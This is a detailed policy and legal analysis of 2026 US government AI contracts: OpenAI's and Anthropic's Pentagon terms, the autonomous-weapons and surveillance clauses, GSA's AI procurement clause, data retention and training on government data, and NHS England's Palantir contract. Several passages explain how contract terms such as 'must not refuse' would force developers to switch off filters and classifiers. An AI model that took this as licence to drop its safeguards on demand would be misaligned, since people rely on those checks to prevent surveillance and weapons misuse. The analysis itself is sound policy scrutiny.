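| OpenAI on surveillance, 2 March | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals" | A promise by the government | Collection that nobody intended |
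| OpenAI on hosting | "cloud-only deployment, with a safety stack that we run" | Technical safeguard | What a model in the cloud can do for a weapon elsewhere |

The February wording on surveillance gave OpenAI very little. It listed the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and the Department's directives, all of which the Department already had to obey. Restating a law in a contract has some use, because breaking the law then also breaches the contract, but it prohibits nothing new. The Decoder made the same criticism of "all lawful" use, saying it left "plenty of wiggle room".

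On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and records the Pentagon's understanding that this includes tracking them with personal data bought from brokers. This appears to be a real concession, because agencies can lawfully do a good deal with bought data. The first sentence of the new wording opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids only what those laws forbid. The second sentence makes that argument harder by stating what the Pentagon takes the limit to mean. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap, because they exclude cases where a model gathers more about Americans than its user intended, which was one of Anthropic's worries about Claude.

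The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This promise is easier to check than one about the customer's intentions, because it concerns who the customer is.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for technical safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack (the filters and trained refusals around the model), can update its classifiers, and will keep cleared employees involved. Anthropic had none of this with Claude Gov after delivering the model. But Anthropic's two contractual bans were more strictly worded, at least for weapons, because they did not depend on the Department's own rules.

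The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the company could interfere with a model during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. Oddly, it then signed with OpenAI, which says it runs the filters itself. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it could block a lawful request during an operation. Perhaps the Department objected more to a written ban than to a technical one, or expected OpenAI's filters to follow the law closely. The contract extracts that OpenAI published contain no clause on its discretion over the safety stack, so it is unclear what would happen if the filters blocked a use that "all lawful purposes" allows.

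### Google and xAI

Google and xAI supplied models for unclassified work before either had a classified agreement. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that by mid-February 2026 they and OpenAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work. No promise replaced those guardrails. The Pentagon was then pressing all three companies to accept "all lawful purposes" for both classified and unclassified work. An official told Axios that one had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

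The official said this while negotiating in public and had a strong incentive to make Anthropic look isolated. If a supplier permits "all lawful purposes" without adding further terms, the law is the only limit left in the contract. Outsiders have had trouble finding out what further terms there were. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) explains that The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

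Michael also had a financial interest in one of the suppliers he was judging. The Next Web noted that he held stock in xAI, according to financial disclosures reported by the Guardian and ProPublica. This doesn't show that the holding influenced him, and Hegseth and Trump took the same position without it. Still, if he had held stock in Anthropic while negotiating with one of its rivals, that rival would have preferred a different negotiator.

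### What "lawful" leaves open for autonomous weapons

No US statute imposes a general ban on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but it does not expressly require a person to approve each shot. The most detailed American rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense policy that dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023.

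The directive allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Their designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. For a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, it may be enough that a sailor switched the gun on and can switch it off. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and most new kinds need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in an urgent military need.

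OpenAI's clause applies only where some rule requires "human control". The directive's central phrase refers to human judgment, which a commander can exercise by deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. A government lawyer could argue that the directive seldom requires human control in the stricter sense. If so, the clause would seldom apply.

The Department also wrote the directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. If it weakened the directive, a limit that depends on "Department policy" would weaken too. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the present standards would continue to bind the Department after a change. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that later revisions don't count. The sentence on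 human control gives no date and refers to whatever law, regulation or policy "requires", which a reader would normally take to mean the rules in force at the time of use. A clause elsewhere in the contract may hold those rules to their present form. Without one, the Department could change the rule on who controls the weapon, though it would still have a duty to test it.

### One mission under two contracts

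Suppose a commander wants a model to direct a group of armed drones over an enemy coast for six hours. The drones would find and destroy mobile missile launchers without a person approving each attack.

Anthropic's policy forbids the mission, even though the launchers are legitimate targets, the system has passed its tests and senior officials have approved it. The commander could change the plan so that Claude finds and ranks the launchers and an officer approves each strike. That would probably comply, because the ban covers autonomous warfare but not help with targeting. Otherwise the commander would need an exception from Anthropic, which raises the issue from the disputed telephone call again. If the commander went ahead with Claude Gov without one, only the Department and its contractors would be able to notice.

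Under OpenAI's contract, the Department's lawyers would first apply the law of war. They could probably approve the mission if the drones can reliably tell a launcher from a lorry. They would then ask whether any law, regulation or policy requires human control. If senior officials had reviewed the weapon under Directive 3000.09 and found the level of human judgment appropriate, the lawyers could conclude that none does. The weapon would still have to pass testing, but the Department itself decides whether it has passed. If it has, the contract's wording would permit the mission, even though one of OpenAI's red lines is that nobody should use its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

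OpenAI would have to rely on cloud hosting to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It says such weapons need a model on the device itself, which its cloud-only agreement does not allow. This would rule out drones that must carry the whole model because the enemy is jamming their radio links, but it would not obviously rule out a model in a distant data centre that picks the targets and sends coordinates to drones carrying simpler software. The same limit was also proposed during Anthropic's negotiations. The Decoder, again citing the Atlantic, reported that Anthropic rejected it after a brief review because it doubted that modern military systems separate the cloud from the battlefield.

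The last restraint would be OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, which might detect the stream of target requests and stop it. OpenAI would then be blocking an ongoing mission that the Department's lawyers had found lawful and that the published terms appear to allow.

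## Procurement rules that set the government's own terms

Michael and Amodei argued for three months over a few sentences of contract wording. A buyer as large as the US government can try to avoid such arguments by requiring standard wording in every contract of a certain kind, which each seller must accept or lose the business. The Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that the rest of the government can use, both tried this with AI models in 2026.

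GSA's main instrument is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which any federal agency and many state and local governments can order. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it the government's largest commercial marketplace. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT joined it in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. To change the terms, GSA sends every contract holder the same amendment, called a mass modification, which keeps contracts signed years apart on the same terms (Inside Government Contracts, 2025). The law firm PilieroMazza advised sellers to be ready to accept a 2026 mass modification within 60 days. A seller can refuse, but it risks losing its place in the catalogue.

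### Who tells the contracting officer what to write

A contracting officer can commit the government to a contract but can't freely choose its terms. Statutes rank highest, followed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal buying, which each agency supplements with its own rules. Executive orders and memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, govern how agencies use whatever discretion the statutes and regulations leave. A department head's memorandum does the same within one department. The contract ranks lowest, but it is usually the only one of these documents that the seller signs. A memorandum can therefore require an official to demand a term, but the term binds the seller only once it is in the contract.

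Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation tells agencies to buy commercial products on terms close to those other customers get. Documents that rank below the regulation can't override it, which gave sellers an argument against special terms for AI.

A statute, 41 U.S.C. § 1707, also slows the process by generally requiring an agency to publish a purchasing policy for comment before applying it, if the policy will significantly affect outside companies. GSA has a quicker route called a class deviation, a standing permission to depart from the published regulation. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, approved a batch of these in January 2026. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) let contracting officers use new wording immediately and left formal rulemaking for later. Officers can add the wording to an existing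 contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means the seller must get something in return.

Two budget office memoranda restrict what AI vendors can put in their terms. M-25-22, from April 2025, directed agencies to prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, implemented an executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* summarises these principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Pentagon demanded that vendors allow any lawful use of their models, but neither memorandum told agencies to require this.

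### The Pentagon's order of 9 January 2026

Hegseth gave the order in an AI strategy memorandum to the Department of War's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memoranda he issued that day to speed up the military's use of AI. In the key sentence, quoted by Defense One (2026), he directed an under secretary to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. In the same part of the memorandum, he told the Department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

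Counting from 9 January, the 180 days ended on 8 July. The sentence is slightly ambiguous because "within 180 days" directly follows "procured". Either officials had 180 days to insert the language, or the order covered contracts made in the next 180 days. The first reading is much more likely, since a standing policy on AI would hardly lapse after six months.

The order covered "any" contract through which the Department buys AI services. The quoted sentence has no exception for unclassified work or for particular uses, so a contract for a chatbot that drafts travel requests needs the same language as one for a model that helps choose targets. It is less clear whether the order covers a radar with a model inside, since the seller could argue that the Department is buying equipment rather than an AI service.

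Defense One took "any lawful use" to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Department applies to force in general. This is right about the contract, but officers must also follow the Department's directive on autonomous weapons while it remains in effect. A breach of department policy isn't necessarily unlawful, so a supplier whose contract set no limit beyond "any lawful use" would have no complaint under that contract if an officer ignored the directive without breaking the law.

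The memorandum could not change contracts already in force. Anthropic's two-year agreement dated from July 2025, so the Department had to either get the company's consent to change it or stop using the company. The memorandum also left room to bargain over new contracts. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in February and still obtained further limits, so the Department was evidently willing to add to the standard language.

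### What GSA first proposed

GSA published its own clause on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) dates a first version to January, before the break with Anthropic, so the March timing is weak evidence for the JD Supra article's account that GSA was following the Pentagon's lead. GSA may still have borrowed the idea from Hegseth's memorandum, which also dates from January.

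The most aggressive provision in the March draft of GSAR 552.239-7001, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have made the clause part of the description of what the government is buying. That description outranks the seller's software licence, so the clause would have prevailed over any usage policy that conflicted with it. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that this applied even to seller's terms that the government had already accepted.

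The draft gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. The system "must not refuse" to produce an output or analysis because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". But GSA added that this did not require retraining the model or changing its weights.

With that exception, the ban on refusals would have covered only some of the ways a model comes to refuse. A developer can switch off a classifier, raise its threshold, or delete an instruction that accompanies every prompt without changing the model's weights, and it would have had to do so wherever these enforced its own policy. Refusals trained into the model would have stayed. The word "discretionary" is also open to dispute. Blocking a use because a statute forbids it isn't discretionary. But if a developer blocks targeting because it thinks the model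 makes too many mistakes, the developer will call this an engineering judgment and the agency may call it a policy.

The data terms were stricter and much clearer. The government would own everything that went into the system or came out of it, including logs. The contractor and developer could use this material only to perform the contract, to support the system, or for another purpose the contracting officer approved in writing. They could not use it to train or improve a model for other customers, for advertising, or for business decisions. When the contract ended, they had to delete it and certify the deletion. The draft also required "eyes off" handling. Staff could view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each time they did.

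These terms protect the agency's secrets, but they would also have made it harder for a developer to find out whether an agency was breaking the developer's usage policy. The developer's staff could hardly have read a flagged prompt to check for forbidden surveillance, because the service works without such checks. A developer in that position also could not block the use.

The government would also have owned custom work, including any model a contractor made by further training an existing one, while the developer would have kept the base model. That division is awkward in practice because a model with some extra training still contains nearly everything the developer put into the original, so a developer would be nervous about letting a customer own it.

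Within 30 days of the award, contractors had to list every AI system they used on the contract and say whether anyone had modified it to comply with a foreign or commercial rulebook. If a system reasoned in steps or searched for documents, it had to provide a summary of those steps and its sources. Contractors also had to report security incidents within 72 hours and make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one, so that the agency could compare them.

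The draft did not clearly require contractors to report new restrictions, which the Pentagon feared a supplier might quietly add to its next model. Contractors had seven days to report a change that increased bias or weakened guardrails, but a new refusal strengthens a guardrail. To require a report, an agency would have had to argue that the refusal made the model perform worse.

A provision at the end of GSA's draft allowed the parties to an individual order to revise the intellectual property paragraphs, which included the licence and the ban on refusals. A developer whose model an agency badly wanted could therefore have bargained over those terms.

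### Objections and the rewrite

Sellers complained about both the procedure and the substance. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA had issued the clause through its catalogue-update process, outside ordinary rulemaking and with little time to respond. GSA (2026) took comments until 3 April but said it would not formally answer them. The draft would have allowed only American AI and banned components that a foreign entity had made or controlled. Sellers would have struggled to comply because such software commonly includes open-source parts written by people in many countries.

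GSA published a second draft on 17 June that covered only large language models and dropped the ban on foreign components. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the agency had pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose. Lawyers at Wiley wrote in Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the agency had also removed the term against refusals. But lawyers at Jones Walker, in Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026), listed a "no refusals" requirement among the remaining obligations.

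Wiley is probably right, because its lawyers identified the specific provision that GSA removed, while Jones Walker describes the government's aims in general terms. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed a "narrower license grant". That fits Crowell & Moring's account and suggests that some form of licence remained in June.

The second draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies with serious objections, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, and the industry also complained that the rule might exclude open-source AI. The draft required contractors to pass its duties down to the model's developer, which is hard when a contractor has downloaded the model for free from a developer who doesn't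 know about the contract. The software trade group BSA argued that companies offering a language model as a service would be unlikely to be able to comply unless they built and ran custom systems for the government.

Civil-liberties groups concentrated on the "unbiased AI principles". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology sent a joint letter about them. Their worry makes sense if the same official can decide what counts as ideological and end a contract because a model's answers are too ideological. A vendor that wants to keep the contract would then have a reason to train its model to suit whichever administration is in power, and private customers might get the same model.

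GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, and it took effect on 19 October. The table compares it with the March draft on the points that changed most.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Clause in force since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data |
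| Foreign AI | A ban, including on components | A duty to favour US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Improvements derived from government data | The government owns them | The seller keeps general gains that do not draw on or reveal the data |
| Ideology | A "neutral, nonpartisan tool", free of "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" to favour accuracy and objectivity |
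| Suspending use | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | The seller pays reasonable costs | The seller pays at most 25% of the order's value |

The core data terms survived. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that the government owns its data and any custom work, and contractors may not train on the data unless the contract expressly allows it. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) that logs and metadata no longer count as outputs. This could have left a large gap, but the clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works or what it is privately doing. A count of one office's queries might be harmless,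 but a log showing that its questions about a particular port had tripled in a week would fit the definition. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test in July.

The civil-liberties groups got much of what they wanted. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the scaled-back version would do significantly less harm, though an official could still use the accuracy duty to pressure a vendor. The government also kept its contractual right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, reasonably complained that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant.

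Formal rulemaking and another round of comments are still due, so the clause may change again. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule through a refresh set for 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### What the winning wording gets the government

The final clause still overrides a seller's conflicting terms, including any that an employee accepts by clicking a button. It overrides a developer's usage policy only where the two conflict. The March draft created such a conflict by granting a licence for every lawful purpose. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop's summary of the final terms, mentions neither that licence nor a ban on refusals, but a news summary is weak evidence that a term is missing. If both are gone, a developer's ban on some lawful use may stand, because nothing in the clause contradicts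 it.

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to read claimants' public posts and score each person for likely fraud, and that this is lawful but the developer's policy forbids it. Under the March draft, the office would have been entitled to go ahead, and the developer would have had to switch off any filter that enforced the policy. The model might still have refused because of its training. The office could have cited the contract to the reseller that sold it the service, but a reseller can't alter the model's weights, and the draft did not oblige the developer to retrain the model. The office could then have suspended the system or ended the contract, but neither would have produced the scores.

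To get them, the office would need a different model or would have to pay the developer to train one that does the job. The developer would have to agree to the training, so the office would be negotiating again.

A reseller also can't grant rights it doesn't have. If a developer licenses a model to a prime contractor but bans its use for scoring claimants, and the contractor promises an agency every lawful use, the contractor can't keep both promises. The March draft made the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance, so the contractor would have been in breach if the developer enforced its ban. The final clause leaves some of this risk with contractors. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that they may have to meet its requirements even when they don't control the underlying model. A sensible contractor will demand matching terms from the developer before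 bidding, though the developer can refuse.

Standard clauses work better for data than for model behavior, because a company controls what it does with data much more closely than it controls how a model answers an unfamiliar request. The company can leave an agency's files out of its training set and delete them when the contract ends, though the agency may have trouble checking that it did.

Companies can also refuse to sell to the government. Procurement law does not ordinarily force them to bid, and only a handful make frontier models. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said that parts of even the final clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Trade groups have an interest in saying so, and the Pentagon's experience in February suggests that the threat is limited when only one company refuses, since OpenAI signed on the day the government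 broke with Anthropic.

GSA's experience was different because much of the industry objected at once, and civil-liberties groups attacked some of the same provisions. GSA dropped the foreign-component ban and, according to the best available account, the term against refusals. The standard clause was meant to replace bargaining, but GSA spent seven months bargaining over it in public with everyone involved.

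These rules are also fairly easy to undo. GSA can rescind a class deviation, and a new defence secretary could withdraw Hegseth's order with another memorandum. Contracts already signed would keep their wording until the parties changed it, so two agencies using the same model could work under different rules for years.

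## Government data inside a company's model

To follow GSA's rules on government data, a contractor has to know where the data went. Running a model can leave several copies of whatever a user gives it, some lasting for seconds and others for years. If someone trains a model on the data, deleting those copies no longer removes all of it.

### One report's path through a system

Suppose an intelligence officer has a two-page report, classified Secret, about what an informant saw at a foreign port. The officer pastes it into an application on a classified network and asks for a summary.

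The agency owns the report only in a loose sense. US copyright law doesn't protect works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so the agency's control comes from secrecy law, contract terms and possession of the copies. If the agency had bought the record from a data broker, it might hold only a licence.

Encryption protects the report on its way to the server, but the server ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it. While the model writes its answer, the processors keep the text, converted to numbers, and many intermediate results in memory. Whoever administers the machine could in principle copy that memory. The administrator is the agency or a cleared contractor on this network, but would be the developer on a developer's own service. The memory usually holds the report for seconds or minutes, though some services keep the intermediate results for hours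 to speed up follow-up questions. Some newer processors keep memory encrypted while they compute, which can shut out the machine's administrator, but the application still receives the plain text.

Many applications also save the conversation so the officer can return to it later. That copy lasts until somebody deletes it, which the agency may not be allowed to do, because federal records law can require it to keep evidence of official business. The logs and backups may each hold another full copy. An administrator with access to the logs may be able to read the report without permission to open the original. Security staff like to keep logs for a long time because they often discover a spy or a break-in months later.

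A model's summary of a classified document contains the same secret, so it is classified too. It also belongs to the agency under the usual contract terms. The officer who requested it will probably paste it into a briefing, and it will then circulate like any other document.

A government report enters a model's weights only if someone trains the model on it. For example, an agency that wants summaries in its house style might have a contractor fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on a small set of old reports with good summaries. The people who prepare these examples can read the reports, and anyone who can use the tuned model may be able to extract parts of the reports for as long as a copy of its weights exists.

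### What developers promise about logs and training

Developers' standard terms for paying organisations already ruled out most training on customer data before GSA's clause. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they did not train on business customers' content by default. When Anthropic began training that year on the chats of consumers who did not opt out, it excluded Claude Gov and its other commercial services. An official who uses a personal account for work may therefore give away rights that the agency's contract would have protected.

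The promises about retention had more exceptions. OpenAI ordinarily kept text sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved some customers for no retention. Anthropic normally deleted commercial customers' text within 30 days, but if its safety systems flagged a prompt, it could keep the text for two years and the risk scores for seven. Under such a rule, a developer keeps flagged prompts the longest, and an intelligence agency's flagged prompts may be among its most secret. The rule has no effect on prompts sent to Claude Gov, because Anthropic never receives them. The Department and its contractors decide how long to keep their own copies.

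A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected consumers and ordinary API users for about four months, but not customers with a no-retention agreement. For secret material, an agency should choose a service that never stores the text over one that promises to delete it later.

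The Pentagon's standard clause for cloud services is stricter than most developers' terms. A contractor may access or use government data only as the contract authorises, and this limit continues after the contract ends. Handling the data also generates records, which the contractor may use only to run the service unless the contracting officer approves another use in writing.

### Ownership, licences and learning

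An owner of data can decide who may use it, and can license others to use it for a stated purpose, usually for a limited time. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains that under GSA's March draft, contractors would have had only a revocable licence to government data, and any intellectual property rights they acquired in it would have passed to the government immediately. When a licence like this ends, the contractor can delete its copies, which leaves little to dispute.

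When a company trains a model on government data, each example slightly changes a huge number of weights, and later examples change the same weights again. No particular part of the model file holds a given report, so nobody can cut it out, and deleting the training set doesn't change the weights.

The model may have learned only a point of style, such as putting the date first. It may also have learned that someone with a certain job at the port talks to the Americans, or even memorised whole sentences. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one with a person's name, address and phone number. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. Models memorise more as they get larger, and they are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly. A report that appeared once in the training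 data may leave no recoverable trace, but the agency would find this very hard to prove.

The reliable way to remove the report is to delete the tuned model and tune the original again without it. An agency can usually afford this. If a developer had included the report in a frontier model's initial training, starting again could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper "unlearning" methods train the model to stop producing the material, but researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten text with a little more training or a different prompt. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model as well as the data. The Federal Trade Commission did so in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app company that had developed face recognition using its customers' pictures.

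A trainer can also limit in advance what a model learns from any one record. Differential privacy does this by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and any set S of possible resulting models. The training method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including the port report can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. But the guarantee covers one record, and the informant may appear in ten. The bound for all ten together is e^1, so an outcome could become up to about 2.7 times as likely. The noise also makes the model worse, particularly when the agency has few examples to train on.

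Agencies can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the reports in a database that the model searches. If they delete a report, the model can no longer find it, though copies may remain in logs and old conversations. The database can also check whether the officer asking has permission to see the port reports, which a fine-tuned model can't do reliably. Fine-tuning seems better suited to teaching a model style and jargon than secret facts.

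### Who owns the tuned weights

The federal government's rights in software depend mainly on whether it is commercial and who paid to develop it. For commercial software, the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement generally direct agencies to accept the licence the developer gives other customers, provided it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. A frontier model that thousands of companies use will usually qualify as commercial software, so the government gets permission to use it under such a licence.

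Custom work is more generous to the government. Under the standard civilian clause, it gets "unlimited rights" in data and software that a contractor first produces under the contract. Despite the name, this is a licence. The government may copy, change and share the work, but the contractor can often keep the copyright. The defence supplement looks at who paid:

- If the government paid for all the development, it gets unlimited rights.
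- If both paid, it gets "government purpose rights", so it can share the software with other contractors for government work but can't let them sell it. These normally become unlimited rights after five years.
- If the company paid for everything, the government gets only restricted rights to use the software.

A tuned model fits these rules badly, because the company may have spent a billion dollars on the original and the government a few hundred thousand on the tuning. The defence rules let the parties divide software into its smallest separable parts. This works well if the contractor trains an "adapter", a small separate file of adjustments applied to the original model. The government can have broad rights in the adapter while the developer keeps the model, though the adapter is useless without the model. If the tuning changes the model's main weights instead, the parties could subtract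 the old weights from the new ones and treat the difference like an adapter.

The law is also unsettled on whether weights count as software or as data, and whether copyright protects them at all, since a training process rather than a human author sets the numbers. A developer could argue that tuning is a customary modification of a commercial product, so its ordinary licence still applies. The Pentagon's cloud clause may help the agency, because it restricts what contractors can do with information they create by processing government data. It makes an exception for algorithms "not uniquely applied" to that data. Weights tuned for one agency look like restricted information, but a general model that improved slightly from the same data might fall within the exception.

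Because so much is unsettled, an agency that wants the tuned weights should say so in the contract. GSA's clause does this for custom work, and Crowell & Moring noted that the June draft expressly protected a contractor's existing "Background Data". But owning the custom part doesn't give an agency a permanent right to the developer's original model, so when that model's licence expires, the agency could own a tuned version that it can't lawfully run.

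Secrecy can make it matter less who legally owns a tuned model. An agency would normally have to treat a model tuned on Secret reports as Secret, so even a developer that owned it couldn't take it back to an office that isn't cleared for Secret material. The developer won't want the agency to pass the tuned model to another contractor, since that would give away the original model too.

### England's health service and Palantir

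NHS England, the national body for England's public health service, signed a contract with Palantir in November 2023 for the Federated Data Platform. The contract has a forecast value of up to £330 million (Contracts Finder, 2024). The platform is mainly a data-analysis system rather than a language model, but it raises most of the same questions about data, and the contract is public. According to the parliamentary briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), hospitals use it to connect records held in different systems, for example to schedule operations. Each hospital trust controls its own version, and NHS England runs a national one.

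In UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. NHS England's *Part 2* (2025), an annex of processing instructions, names NHS England as the controller for the part of the national platform that receives incoming data, and Palantir and the data company IQVIA as processors. Amazon and Microsoft work under them as sub-processors. The main contract terms are in NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023).

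| Subject | What the contract requires or allows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | Palantir may use it only to perform the contract, and may not base a product on any "information, learning or insight derived from it" | Palantir may still collect statistics on how people use the service |
| Custom work | NHS England owns the project-specific intellectual property | This excludes know-how and trade secrets, which NHS England may use under a permanent licence |
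| Skills | The confidentiality clause lets each side reuse "techniques, ideas or know-how" | It is hard to separate an engineer's skill from an insight into NHS data |
| Other companies | Palantir needs written consent before another firm processes personal data, and is liable for what that firm does | NHS England has to keep track of the whole chain |
| End of the contract | Palantir must return or destroy material, as NHS England chooses | Electronic copies need only cease to be "readily accessible", "so far as reasonably practicable" |

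The last term is weaker than it should be, but a separate clause requires Palantir to delete or return personal data, including copies, if NHS England tells it to in writing. NHS England should give that instruction. It has plenty of time to draft it, since The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the contract will run until March 2029.

The ban on learning from NHS data is unusually broad. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives training an AI model on the data as an example of what Palantir can't do, but the wording also covers a product based on an insight that a person got from the data. The permission to reuse know-how doesn't lift the ban, because it is an exception only to the confidentiality clause. The ban would be hard to enforce, though. An engineer who has spent three years repairing hospital data feeds will remember what goes wrong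 with them, and NHS England could hardly prove that a later Palantir product drew on that memory.

Critics have also attacked the ownership terms. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, said in TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'* that the supplier owned all the specially written software and intellectual property and that no know-how would pass to the NHS. He seems to be right about the software, since the contract gives the NHS a permanent licence to it, which an owner wouldn't need. He is wrong about the rest, because NHS England owns the project-specific rights and its licence to the know-how continues after the contract ends. His broader complaint still has some merit, because the licence for Palantir's own platform lasts only for the contract and a handover period, so the NHS could be left with custom parts and no platform to run them on.

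The most serious failure so far concerned who could read the data. Identifiable patient records enter the platform's National Data Integration Tenant, where NHS England has them de-identified before using them elsewhere. In May 2026, City AM's *NHS gives Palantir wider access to patient data amid growing backlash* reported, citing the Financial Times, that officials had approved new administrator roles in the tenant for some outside staff, including Palantir's. In a note, the officials warned of a "risk of loss of public confidence".

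Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian for health and social care, did not know that Palantir's staff had such access. The official data protection assessment that her office reviewed had limited access to NHS England's own staff, according to Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026). NHS England admitted in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* that the assessment was wrong, and apologised. It added that its website had always said authorised supplier staff would have access for approved purposes.

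Palantir told City AM that using the data for anything else would be illegal and "technically impossible", because the NHS oversees detailed access controls. Those controls can stop most people from opening a record, but they don't make misuse impossible, because an administrator who can read the record can also photograph the screen. Logs and legal penalties only make doing so riskier.

### Checking compliance without reading the secrets

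NHS England wants to check what its supplier does with the data, whereas Anthropic was a supplier that couldn't check whether its customer, the Pentagon, obeyed the two bans. If Anthropic had received the Pentagon's prompts, it would have held a running record of what American intelligence officers were worried about. Foreign spies would have tried to steal that record, and the Pentagon would have had a much better reason to fear the company's influence. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance didn't solve this, because a clearance makes a company eligible to handle secrets, but the government still decides which secrets the company needs to know.

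One proposal is for the developer's own cleared employees to monitor how the agency uses the model. The NHS platform already has vetted outside staff. A health minister said in a written answer to Parliament that administrators of the integration tenant need government security clearance and approval from an NHS England director or someone more senior (Gill, 2026, *NHS*). But they are there to keep the platform running, not to police the NHS. If one of OpenAI's cleared employees saw forbidden surveillance at the Pentagon, they couldn't lawfully describe the details to an uncleared colleague, who might be the executive deciding whether to end the contract. The agency could also withdraw the employee's clearance, and US courts have rarely reviewed such decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988. The contract would at least need to name someone cleared to receive the complaint, such as the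 agency's inspector general.

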